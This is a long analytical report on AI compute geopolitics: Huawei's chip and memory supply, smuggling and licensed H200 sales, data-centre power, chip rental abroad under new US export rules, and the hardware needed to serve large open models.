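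Two assumptions make the forecast of 1% less certain than it looks. First, Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but the amount is still undecided and early reports gave about 1,000. With the larger figure, Nvidia would get roughly a quarter as much computing power from each gigabyte, and the gap would be nearer 25 to 1 than 100 to 1. Second, the calculation leaves out chips like the 950PR, which have no HBM but probably use Chinese memory. Adding the 750,000 made in 2026 would bring that year's output from Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's roadmap doesn't suggest that it plans to rely on such memory in later chips, but a prolonged shortage could change that.

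Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Measured this way, its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028 in the same forecast. That is still very low, but it may be the more relevant figure for a country that mainly wants to run finished models.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2030 output in an optimistic case where China's manufacturers start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026. That would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, and 6% to 9% of its 2030 output if Nvidia doubled production again by then. The estimate is rough and assumes specifications for a chip Huawei hasn't described yet.

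### Huawei's roadmap and the case for faster progress

Huawei has sped up the AI chip schedule it first published in 2025. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The Ascend 970 was due in late 2028 under the earlier schedule, followed by the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030.

The performance targets have risen too. The original plan implied a fourfold gain over two generations, but the new target is sevenfold, according to Somala and Bye. A sevenfold gain over the 950 would bring the 970 about level with Nvidia's B300, which is already on sale. Much of the improvement comes from redesigning the chips to work with less precise numbers, which take less silicon to process. Developers increasingly run models this way, so the gain is useful, but it won't help with calculations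 that need more precision.

Chinese chips had been catching up for years. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in mid-2025. The gap is now about sevenfold in rated speed, partly because the newer comparison uses 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's latest chips handle especially well, while the 2025 comparison used 16-bit numbers. The earlier trend included Huawei's 910C, whose performance depended partly on dies made by TSMC, so the trend is a poor guide to what China can do with its own factories.

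#### Larger systems and better software

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack, and each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later. Huawei can't give every pair of chips in such a system a full-speed connection, so congestion may slow data travelling between distant racks.

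Models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can run across many chips that each hold a small part of the model. If the software keeps most of the traffic local, a large group of Huawei's Ascend chips could run such models much better than the chips' individual ratings suggest. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that outsiders would need to check this.

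Huawei's software could also improve quickly. Nvidia learned what to fix in CUDA from demanding customers, and export controls are now sending similar customers to Huawei. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips, which makes switching easier. Epoch AI accepts that customer feedback could raise the real performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications imply, but thinks this process has barely started. It notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

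#### Stacking logic

Huawei's main method for increasing transistor density without a better lithography machine is to stack layers of logic vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. The equipment for bonding the layers is largely outside American export controls, and YMTC, a Chinese memory manufacturer, already uses the technique. Huawei says that its first partly folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

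The yield formula shows why Huawei is starting with phones. Epoch AI takes a phone die of 137 mm² and assumes that 70% of such dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. If the manufacturer bonds two whole wafers together without being able to pick out the good dies first, both dies in a pair have to be sound:

Phone chip: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

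Large AI chip: 0.12 × 0.12 = just over 1%

Using smaller dies and testing each one before bonding would help. Large AI chips also produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. The first folded Ascend isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman.

These plans give China a reasonable chance of running models more efficiently than its chip ratings suggest. They do less to increase the total chip supply before 2030, because most of them don't produce more HBM. For China's share to grow much faster than forecast, either CXMT would have to expand beyond its already ambitious plans or Huawei would have to find good uses for chips with cheaper memory. Early success with EUV lithography would help with density but not with the memory shortage.

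### Proxy orders, smuggling and licensed sales

The largest known leak to Huawei was of logic dies made by TSMC. American rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million Ascend dies to Huawei shell companies. TSMC says it followed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities after a die found in a Huawei chip matched one it had made for Sophgo.

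The total may have been nearer 3 million. A 910B has one of these dies and a 910C has two. Epoch AI's figures for late 2024 to 2026 come to about 300,000 910Bs and 1.04 million 910Cs, with a fifth of the parts lost in packaging:

(300,000 + 2 × 1,040,000) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3 million dies

SMIC made some of Huawei's chips, but TSMC's dies could have supplied most of Huawei's output in this period. The United States has since made such orders harder to place. Its rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since November 19 narrows the ways a manufacturer can show that a chip is not restricted.

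Smuggled memory is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated the amount from the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China. It treated any unusual rise in revenue as smuggling and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed price, and it calls the result highly speculative. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

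Finished chips also spread through smuggling. Blablová and Rahman think smugglers brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024, when about a million less powerful ones arrived legally. Investigators have since looked closely at Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an inquiry into diverted chips in Singapore.

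#### The H200

Legal sales to China have fluctuated with US and Chinese policy. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to export the H200 to China case by case, and it approved ten Chinese buyers. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but on their way to China they have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

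Beijing then became the main obstacle. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries but had to keep most of their allowances, of up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those H200s provide about two-thirds as much compute as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

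Nvidia has stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company's forecast included no licensed sales to China, after it sold $2.4 billion of such products in the previous quarter. Kress didn't say why or for how long. As of mid-November, then, a Chinese company that wanted these chips needed an American licence, Beijing's approval and a willing seller, and it lacked the last two.

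China is forgoing compute that its companies want, presumably to guarantee a market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Huawei thinks it has overtaken Nvidia in China, though it hasn't released the figures behind that claim. The policy makes sense if Beijing expects to lose access to American chips eventually. The policy also makes China's present shortage partly a choice, one that a smaller state without a chipmaker like Huawei to protect would be unlikely to make.

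### What this means for states with no chip industry

A state with no chip industry can't realistically build one to escape exclusion. It would need all the stages in the first table, and China still lacks competitive versions of several after years of state funding. The state could design its own chip, but it would need a foreign factory willing to make it, and the American rules on unapproved designers are meant to prevent that.

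Huawei, which looks like the obvious alternative supplier, has put its global plans for AI chips on hold, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Days earlier, the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) had mentioned Malaysia and Egypt as markets the company was exploring. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that Ascend production falls far short of Chinese demand and that the company has no plans for now to expand fully overseas. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reported that the 910C had already sold out there by August.

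Even under a generous export policy, Huawei would supply few chips to other countries at present. If it sold a tenth of its 2026 output abroad, all its foreign customers together would get 88,000 H100-equivalents, which Nvidia produces in about a day and a half. Those customers would also risk American sanctions, because the United States treats the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world as a possible breach of its export rules.

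This could change by the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, a tenth of Huawei's output would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the company's entire production in 2026. That could meet the basic needs of several smaller countries, though it would leave a large one far from parity. China would still have to value allies or export income more than extra compute at home. The threat to withhold chips under an agreement that excludes some states is therefore strongest in the next few years, and it would weaken sooner if China stayed outside the agreement.

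Smuggling could also matter more to a small state than it does to China. The tens of thousands of chips that reached China illegally in 2024 added little to its supply, but they would be a large national stock for most countries. A state would still need to replace the chips as they failed or became outdated, and its suppliers would face a growing legal risk.

For now, most of these states depend on decisions in Washington. BIS, the agency that runs American export controls, presented its November rule mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad (BIS 2026). But the rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. It restores the same requirement for several groups of countries, including one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

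Morrison Foerster notes that buyers headquartered in the United States don't need a licence in the five newly listed countries. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. The chips would be in Malaysia, but the American company would decide who used them.

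## Large data centres and the electricity they need

A state that gets AI chips still has to house, power, cool and connect them before it can train a large model. Construction and electricity are much less concentrated than the chips. China has plenty of both, while the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, struggles to connect new sites to its grid.

### From chips to a working cluster

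During training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before the next step begins. A chip that is waiting for another does no useful work, so a cluster needs very fast links. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can exchange data with any other. It has more computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip rack, although each Nvidia chip is about three times as powerful:

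384 ÷ 72 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.8 times as much

The extra chips use more electricity. According to a forum comment in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, the system is less efficient than Nvidia's in cost and power, and nobody outside knew whether it was reliable enough for large training runs.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, so an ordinary data centre usually can't cool them. This helps explain why Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found many empty data centres in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute the mismatch to the industry having grown up serving small customers. A site also needs roughly twice as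 much power as its chips are rated for, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Chinese campus cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of IT power (the power available to servers and networking equipment). That is about $38 billion a gigawatt. At the same price, the $33 billion investment Saudi Arabia has announced would pay for less than a gigawatt, although the cost would differ with Nvidia's chips and Saudi building costs.

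American companies can spend much more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion a quarter. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter, and all three spent more cash than they took in. The actual gap is somewhat smaller than eightfold, because the Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the country's biggest spender.

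### Counting chips from space at Horinger

The campus behind the $6.4 billion estimate is a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and one of the largest AI data centres in China. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips the campus holds, so Cottier and Bye worked out the number from satellite images.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones have many more. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and from that how much power its servers could use, which came to 286 MW in total.

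Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the rate reported for the Horinger area, which lowers its estimate of the capacity in use at the four buildings to 216 MW. Three of the four, which account for 170 MW, showed signs of operating by August 2026, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in a satellite image.

The images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye therefore used Huawei's estimated sales over time and assumed that chips enter use four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 of an H100 for each 910C, that is roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents.

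The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because the estimate multiplies several uncertain steps together. The middle of the range would mean that Horinger had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute. Horinger has about 7% of that, or 12% at the top of the interval. Cottier and Bye looked at other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

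Horinger is still big enough to train today's open models. At 40% of their rated speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would complete the training run for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about two days. Huawei's chips might not run that efficiently in training, since DeepSeek failed to train R2 on them. But even at a tenth of that speed, the run would take only three weeks. The gap with Colossus 2 matters more for the largest new models and the many experiments that come before them.

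#### How long the campus took to build

Workers began clearing land for the campus in October 2023. According to Epoch AI, the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Each building has taken about two years from the start of work on its shell to full operation. That is slow for China, where Everlyn and colleagues report that developers routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under 12 months. They attribute this speed to ample power and labour and the absence of public protests. Epoch AI counts the time until a building runs at roughly full capacity, so a wait for chips may explain part of the difference.

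The fifth building will probably use the less powerful Ascend 950. Epoch AI projects that it will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW of power demand, or 3.6 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW in the buildings now running. China can supply that much power, but such chips would be a poor choice for a country with a weak grid.

### How large the American lead is

Comparing the largest site in each country doesn't show which has more compute in total, since a country could spread its chips over many medium-sized sites. Several researchers have estimated the national totals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China 15%. The compute researcher Lennart Heim puts the shares at 77% and 12%. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), from the Washington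 think tank the Institute for Progress, gives a ratio of about eight to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives about nine to one. Both of these papers also compare the leading laboratories.

| Estimate | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 to 1 | Known AI clusters located in each country, 2025 |
| Heim | 6.4 to 1 | Shares of the world's AI compute |
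| Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | National compute capacity |
| Epoch AI | 7.2 to 1 | Where the compute sold since 2022 ended up, including Chinese-made chips |
| Institute for Progress | 8 to 1 | National compute |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | National AI compute |
| Parrack | 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory in each country |
| Institute for Progress | 10 to 1 | The top five laboratories in each country |

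The national estimates are closer than they look. If compute doubles every nine months, the difference between 6.4 to one and nine to one amounts to only about four months of lag. The lowest ratio, five to one in 2025, is also the oldest, and it relies on a count of known clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such counts are lower bounds for China, because they include only verified systems and the country reveals little about its computing infrastructure. If clusters are missing, the true American lead in 2025 was smaller than five to one. The higher ratios since then probably reflect both a different way of counting and faster American growth.

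The definition of a country's compute makes a bigger difference. A chip in Malaysia might belong to an American company and serve a Chinese one. Epoch AI's ratio of 7.2 is based on where the chips are. Its separate estimates of who owns the chips leave out those smuggled into China, and they assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies could use a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The companies had bought about 460,000 of these legally, smuggled in 450,000 and got 900,000 from domestic chipmakers. They rented the remaining million or so abroad. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI models need, came to almost the same total. That is encouraging, though both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

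ChinaTalk takes the world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of those were in the United States, as Epoch AI's shares suggest, that would be 14.4 million. The ratio then depends heavily on rented chips:

Chips inside China only: 14.4 ÷ 1.8 = 8 to 1

Including chips rented abroad: 14.4 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 5 to 1

Cloud rental seems to have given Chinese companies extra compute equal to more than half of what they have in China. This estimate combines figures from two sources, and some of the rented chips may be in the United States.

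#### Laboratories compared with countries

The two laboratory estimates appear to conflict, most likely because Chinese laboratories vary greatly in size. If the top five American laboratories have ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, the average American laboratory should have ten times as much as the average Chinese one, well above Parrack's ratio of 3.5. But Parrack's ratio would depend on which Chinese laboratory is compared with the leading American one. Everlyn and colleagues find that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, while Moonshot is short of chips.

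Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If the Chinese government gave one laboratory 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese laboratory has now, that laboratory would match a leading American one, with no change in either country's total. Other Chinese companies would have to give up chips they use to serve customers. For a single urgent project, though, the ratio of compute between laboratories is a better guide than the ratio between countries.

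### Compute in the rest of the world

By Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. Much of that is probably under American control, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) run data centres in many countries and owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments own little AI compute in any country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

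Countries other than the United States and China have a larger share of ordinary data centres than of AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the United States will have 56 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026 and China over 24 GW. The rest of Asia has about 15 GW, Europe, the Middle East and Africa 14 GW, and Latin America 2 GW, so everyone outside the two leaders has about 28% of the capacity. The American lead over China is only 2.3 to one, far below its lead in AI compute. Other researchers' estimates for China differ by up to a factor of 15, so the Chinese figure is less certain than the American one.

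Several countries plan to build much more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced gigawatt-scale plans for 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 GW in Brazil. These total almost 24 GW, about as much as China's fleet today. Even so, the forecast puts the combined share of all countries outside the United States, China and Europe at only about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade, because the leaders are building too.

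Announcing a data centre also costs much less than building one, so some of the planned sites may never be built. The sites will need chips that most of these countries have to import, and those in the Gulf are also exposed to a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis there probably wouldn't derail AI construction worldwide, but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

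### Where electricity is scarce

Electricity, like chips, is a rival input, meaning that one user's use leaves less for others. But the countries with the most spare electricity are often not the ones with the most chips.

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Since 2020, China has added nearly 2,000 GW of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 GW in the United States (Wang, Freedom Frequency). The Chinese government wants to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable.

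AI uses very little of this. If the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China needed as much power as those at Horinger and ran all year, they would use:

1.8 million × 2.1 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 33 billion kilowatt-hours

That is 0.3% of China's electricity. Even if all 24 GW of Chinese data centres ran at full power all year, they would need only 2%. The 56 GW in the United States would need 11% of US electricity. Actual use is lower in both countries because no data centre runs at full power all the time.

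In the United States the more immediate problem is getting power to a particular site. Yew and Wen cite estimates from the International Energy Agency that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The fastest data centre projects have taken only months, so a company that doesn't generate its own power can have a finished building and its chips long before the grid can fully power them. The United States also imports many of its transformers, including some from China, so it depends on a rival for part of its grid, as China does for part of its chip supply.

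OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its advantage in AI if the "electron gap" with China persists. The company would benefit from quicker permits, so its warning calls for some caution, but the delays are real. Elon Musk goes further and predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because it generates so much electricity.

That prediction gives electricity too much weight. Cheap power lets a country use less efficient chips, but the country still needs enough of them. To match Colossus 2 with the kind of chips at Horinger, China would need about 2.4 GW of IT power. It plans to add that much generating capacity every three days, or perhaps every week or two after allowing for the hours when wind and solar plants produce little. But it would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold only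 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

The position of other states depends on what they already have. The Gulf states can offer power to American companies that can't get enough at home, which gives these states bargaining power and the companies a reason to oppose excluding them. Export controls can't take away a country's own gas or sunlight, though they could stop it from buying turbines and transformers. Poor states with unreliable grids would have to spend years building power lines before they could use a large shipment of chips.

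### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't buy or power chips can rent them in another country. It sends its program and data over the internet and gets back a trained model or a model's answers. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to do this, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose, according to Epoch AI's April study of chip smuggling.

ChinaTalk's figure of about a million rented H100-equivalents could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that big Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double to nearly 4 GW between 2026 and 2029. Their figure leaves out hundreds of thousands of chips that these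 companies rent from Western clouds.

A cluster in Johor can train a model as well as one in Beijing can, since the chips that constantly exchange data sit in the same building. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader who commented on its article disagreed on similar grounds and thought that China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Distance becomes a problem when a company rents a few hundred chips from each of many providers, as companies that want to avoid notice may have to do.

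#### The November rule

The BIS rule issued on November 15, which extended licensing to Malaysia and four other countries, also restricts rental by requiring sellers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that this requirement applies to data centres providing significant computing power to firms in restricted countries, and that it takes effect after 90 days, which would be in mid-February 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also describes closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

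BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. If people outside the agency can write such a rule, renters are unlikely to be able to predict the next one.

Requiring a licence for shipments should most clearly affect new data centres. It may do less about chips that were already in Malaysia or elsewhere before the rule, and the authorities would have to know who is using them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk argues that the government cannot enforce its policy until it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. Smaller cloud companies are the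 hardest to monitor, and ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers making persistent requests to them.

A small excluded state could probably hide that it is renting compute more easily than China can. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs only about 1,000 H100s for five and a half months, a tiny part of the world's rented compute, and the state could rent them through a company registered elsewhere. But the data centre's operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can disconnect the customer within minutes. Rental is therefore much better suited to a single training run than to a service that a country relies on every day, because the state can keep the weights once the run is finished.

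### Training across several sites

A developer that has enough chips but can't power them all in one place can divide a training run between sites. The sites then have to exchange a lot of data, because they combine their corrections to the model's weights after each step. For a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 2 bytes for each correction, one exchange involves 5.6 terabytes. A very fast line of 1 terabit (10¹² bits) a second would take 45 seconds to carry it.

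If the calculation for each step took 15 seconds, the chips would spend three-quarters of their time waiting. Developers can avoid most of this wait by having each site run many steps alone before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips wait only 3% of the time. But the copies of the model at different sites diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

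Small sites also lack the memory to train very large models. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the weights and the running averages that guide each correction. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. The 16 H100s allowed in an unmonitored cluster under Scher and colleagues' proposal hold only 1.3 terabytes. Training such a model on unmonitored clusters would require splitting each copy across dozens of sites, which would need to exchange data many times within every step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that.

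Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Copies of the model at distant sites can attempt tasks and send the text back to one central cluster, which adjusts the weights. Each distant site needs only enough memory to run the model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they have less need to keep all their chips together.

China is already linking distant data centres under its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" policy, which moves computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap renewable power and cooler weather. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes eight national hubs that the government wants to join into one network. Such a network helps China send each job to a site with spare capacity, but training one model across all the sites at once is much harder.

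Spreading a training run over several sites adds no chips, so it helps most where power is the main shortage, which is truer of the United States than of China. An excluded state would benefit mainly by being able to combine chips it had bought or smuggled in small batches, as long as each site could hold the model. Dispersed chips would also be harder for outsiders to find. Cottier and Bye could locate the chips at Horinger largely because so much cooling equipment stood in one place.

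## Computing power to run models at scale

Two states that download Kimi K3.1 Pro get equally good answers from it, but the one with a hundred times as many chips can do a hundred times as much work. How much work a given number of chips can do depends on how the model answers a request.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Huawei designed the two versions of its 950 chip for the two stages of answering a request. In the first stage, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens (word fragments) are available from the start, so the chips can fetch each weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. Calculation speed usually limits the chips during this stage.

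In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch weights again for each token. They fetch only some of the weights because Kimi K3, the base of K3.1 Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this design as the main way to make a model larger without increasing the computation for each answer. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, those 104 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes.

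A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips shows how much tighter the memory limit is. Each chip can read 8 terabytes a second and perform 13.5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second. The model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For a single user, the limits are:

Memory: 8 × 8 TB ÷ 52 GB ≈ 1,200 tokens per second

Calculation: 8 × 13.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 520,000 tokens per second

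Actual speeds are lower than either. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 111 tokens a second for one user on eight chips of this generation. Each token takes hundreds of small steps, which add delays that faster memory can't remove, though better software can remove some of them. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how another team raised its program's speed from 44 to 113 tokens a second by rewriting code. Both programs are free to download, so an excluded state gets these gains too, although most of the tuning is for Nvidia and AMD chips.

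Hosts use the idle calculating capacity in two main ways. They answer many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks all the guesses in a single pass. This tripled vLLM's speed for one user to 331 tokens a second. It helps less on a busy server, where checking wrong guesses takes capacity from other users. In LMSYS's tests on ordinary chat, the large model typically rejected five of the eight tokens it checked.

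### The fewest chips that hold the model

Dividing the 1.56 terabytes of K3's weights by the memory on each chip and rounding up gives the smallest number that can hold them.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 13 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 11 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 |

In practice a host needs more, because the chips also have to store data about the text the model has processed so far. vLLM lists a minimum of eight B300s and says the model barely fits on them. Nvidia's instructions use 16 chips of that generation or 32 H200s, and Moonshot AI recommends groups of at least 64 chips. vLLM's set-up guide also links to a version of the weights for Huawei's Ascend chips and a tutorial for running that version.

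The cloud company Hyperstack ran a leading open model on 32 H100 GPUs, a setup the official instructions don't list, at a rental price of $64 an hour. That is about $560,000 a year, so almost any government could afford to run one copy of such a model.

Running K3 might not require a monitored data centre under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. Their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is based on calculation speed, and 16 H100s have too little memory for K3. But Huawei's 950DT has a lot of memory for its speed. Eleven would hold K3's weights but count as only five or six H100-equivalents.

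### How many agents a fleet can run

To estimate how many agents a fleet can support, start with the number of tokens it can process:

Tokens per second = peak operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Huawei's Horinger campus, with its 81,000 H100-equivalents, makes a good example. Each H100-equivalent performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. With 10% utilisation and a model with 50 billion active parameters, roughly the size of the Chinese company Meituan's LongCat 2.0, the campus could process:

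81,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 50 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 million tokens per second

That would be enough for 1.6 million agents at 100 tokens a second each. K3 has about twice as many active parameters, which cuts the total to 78 million tokens a second, or 780,000 agents.

The 10% figure agrees with measurements on Nvidia's chips. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip for K3 when serving many users, and LMSYS reports 2,633. If both used chips that can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, utilisation was between 8% and 11%.

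One reason it is so low is that the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of hardware layout, network and software settings. On average, communication took up 89% of the time, and the slowest combination took 16 times as long as the fastest. A state that built a cluster from smuggled chips and ordinary networking could therefore get much less out of it than you would expect from the number of chips.

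#### Checking the memory limit

Agents also put a heavy load on memory, because the model stores notes on everything it has read and goes back to them for each new token. By LMSYS's figures, K3's notes take about 27 kilobytes for each token of context, plus a fixed 430 megabytes or so per request that the chips both read and rewrite. SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and found that the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input. To write one more token at that length, the chips have to move:

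142,000 × 27 KB + 2 × 430 MB ≈ 4.7 GB

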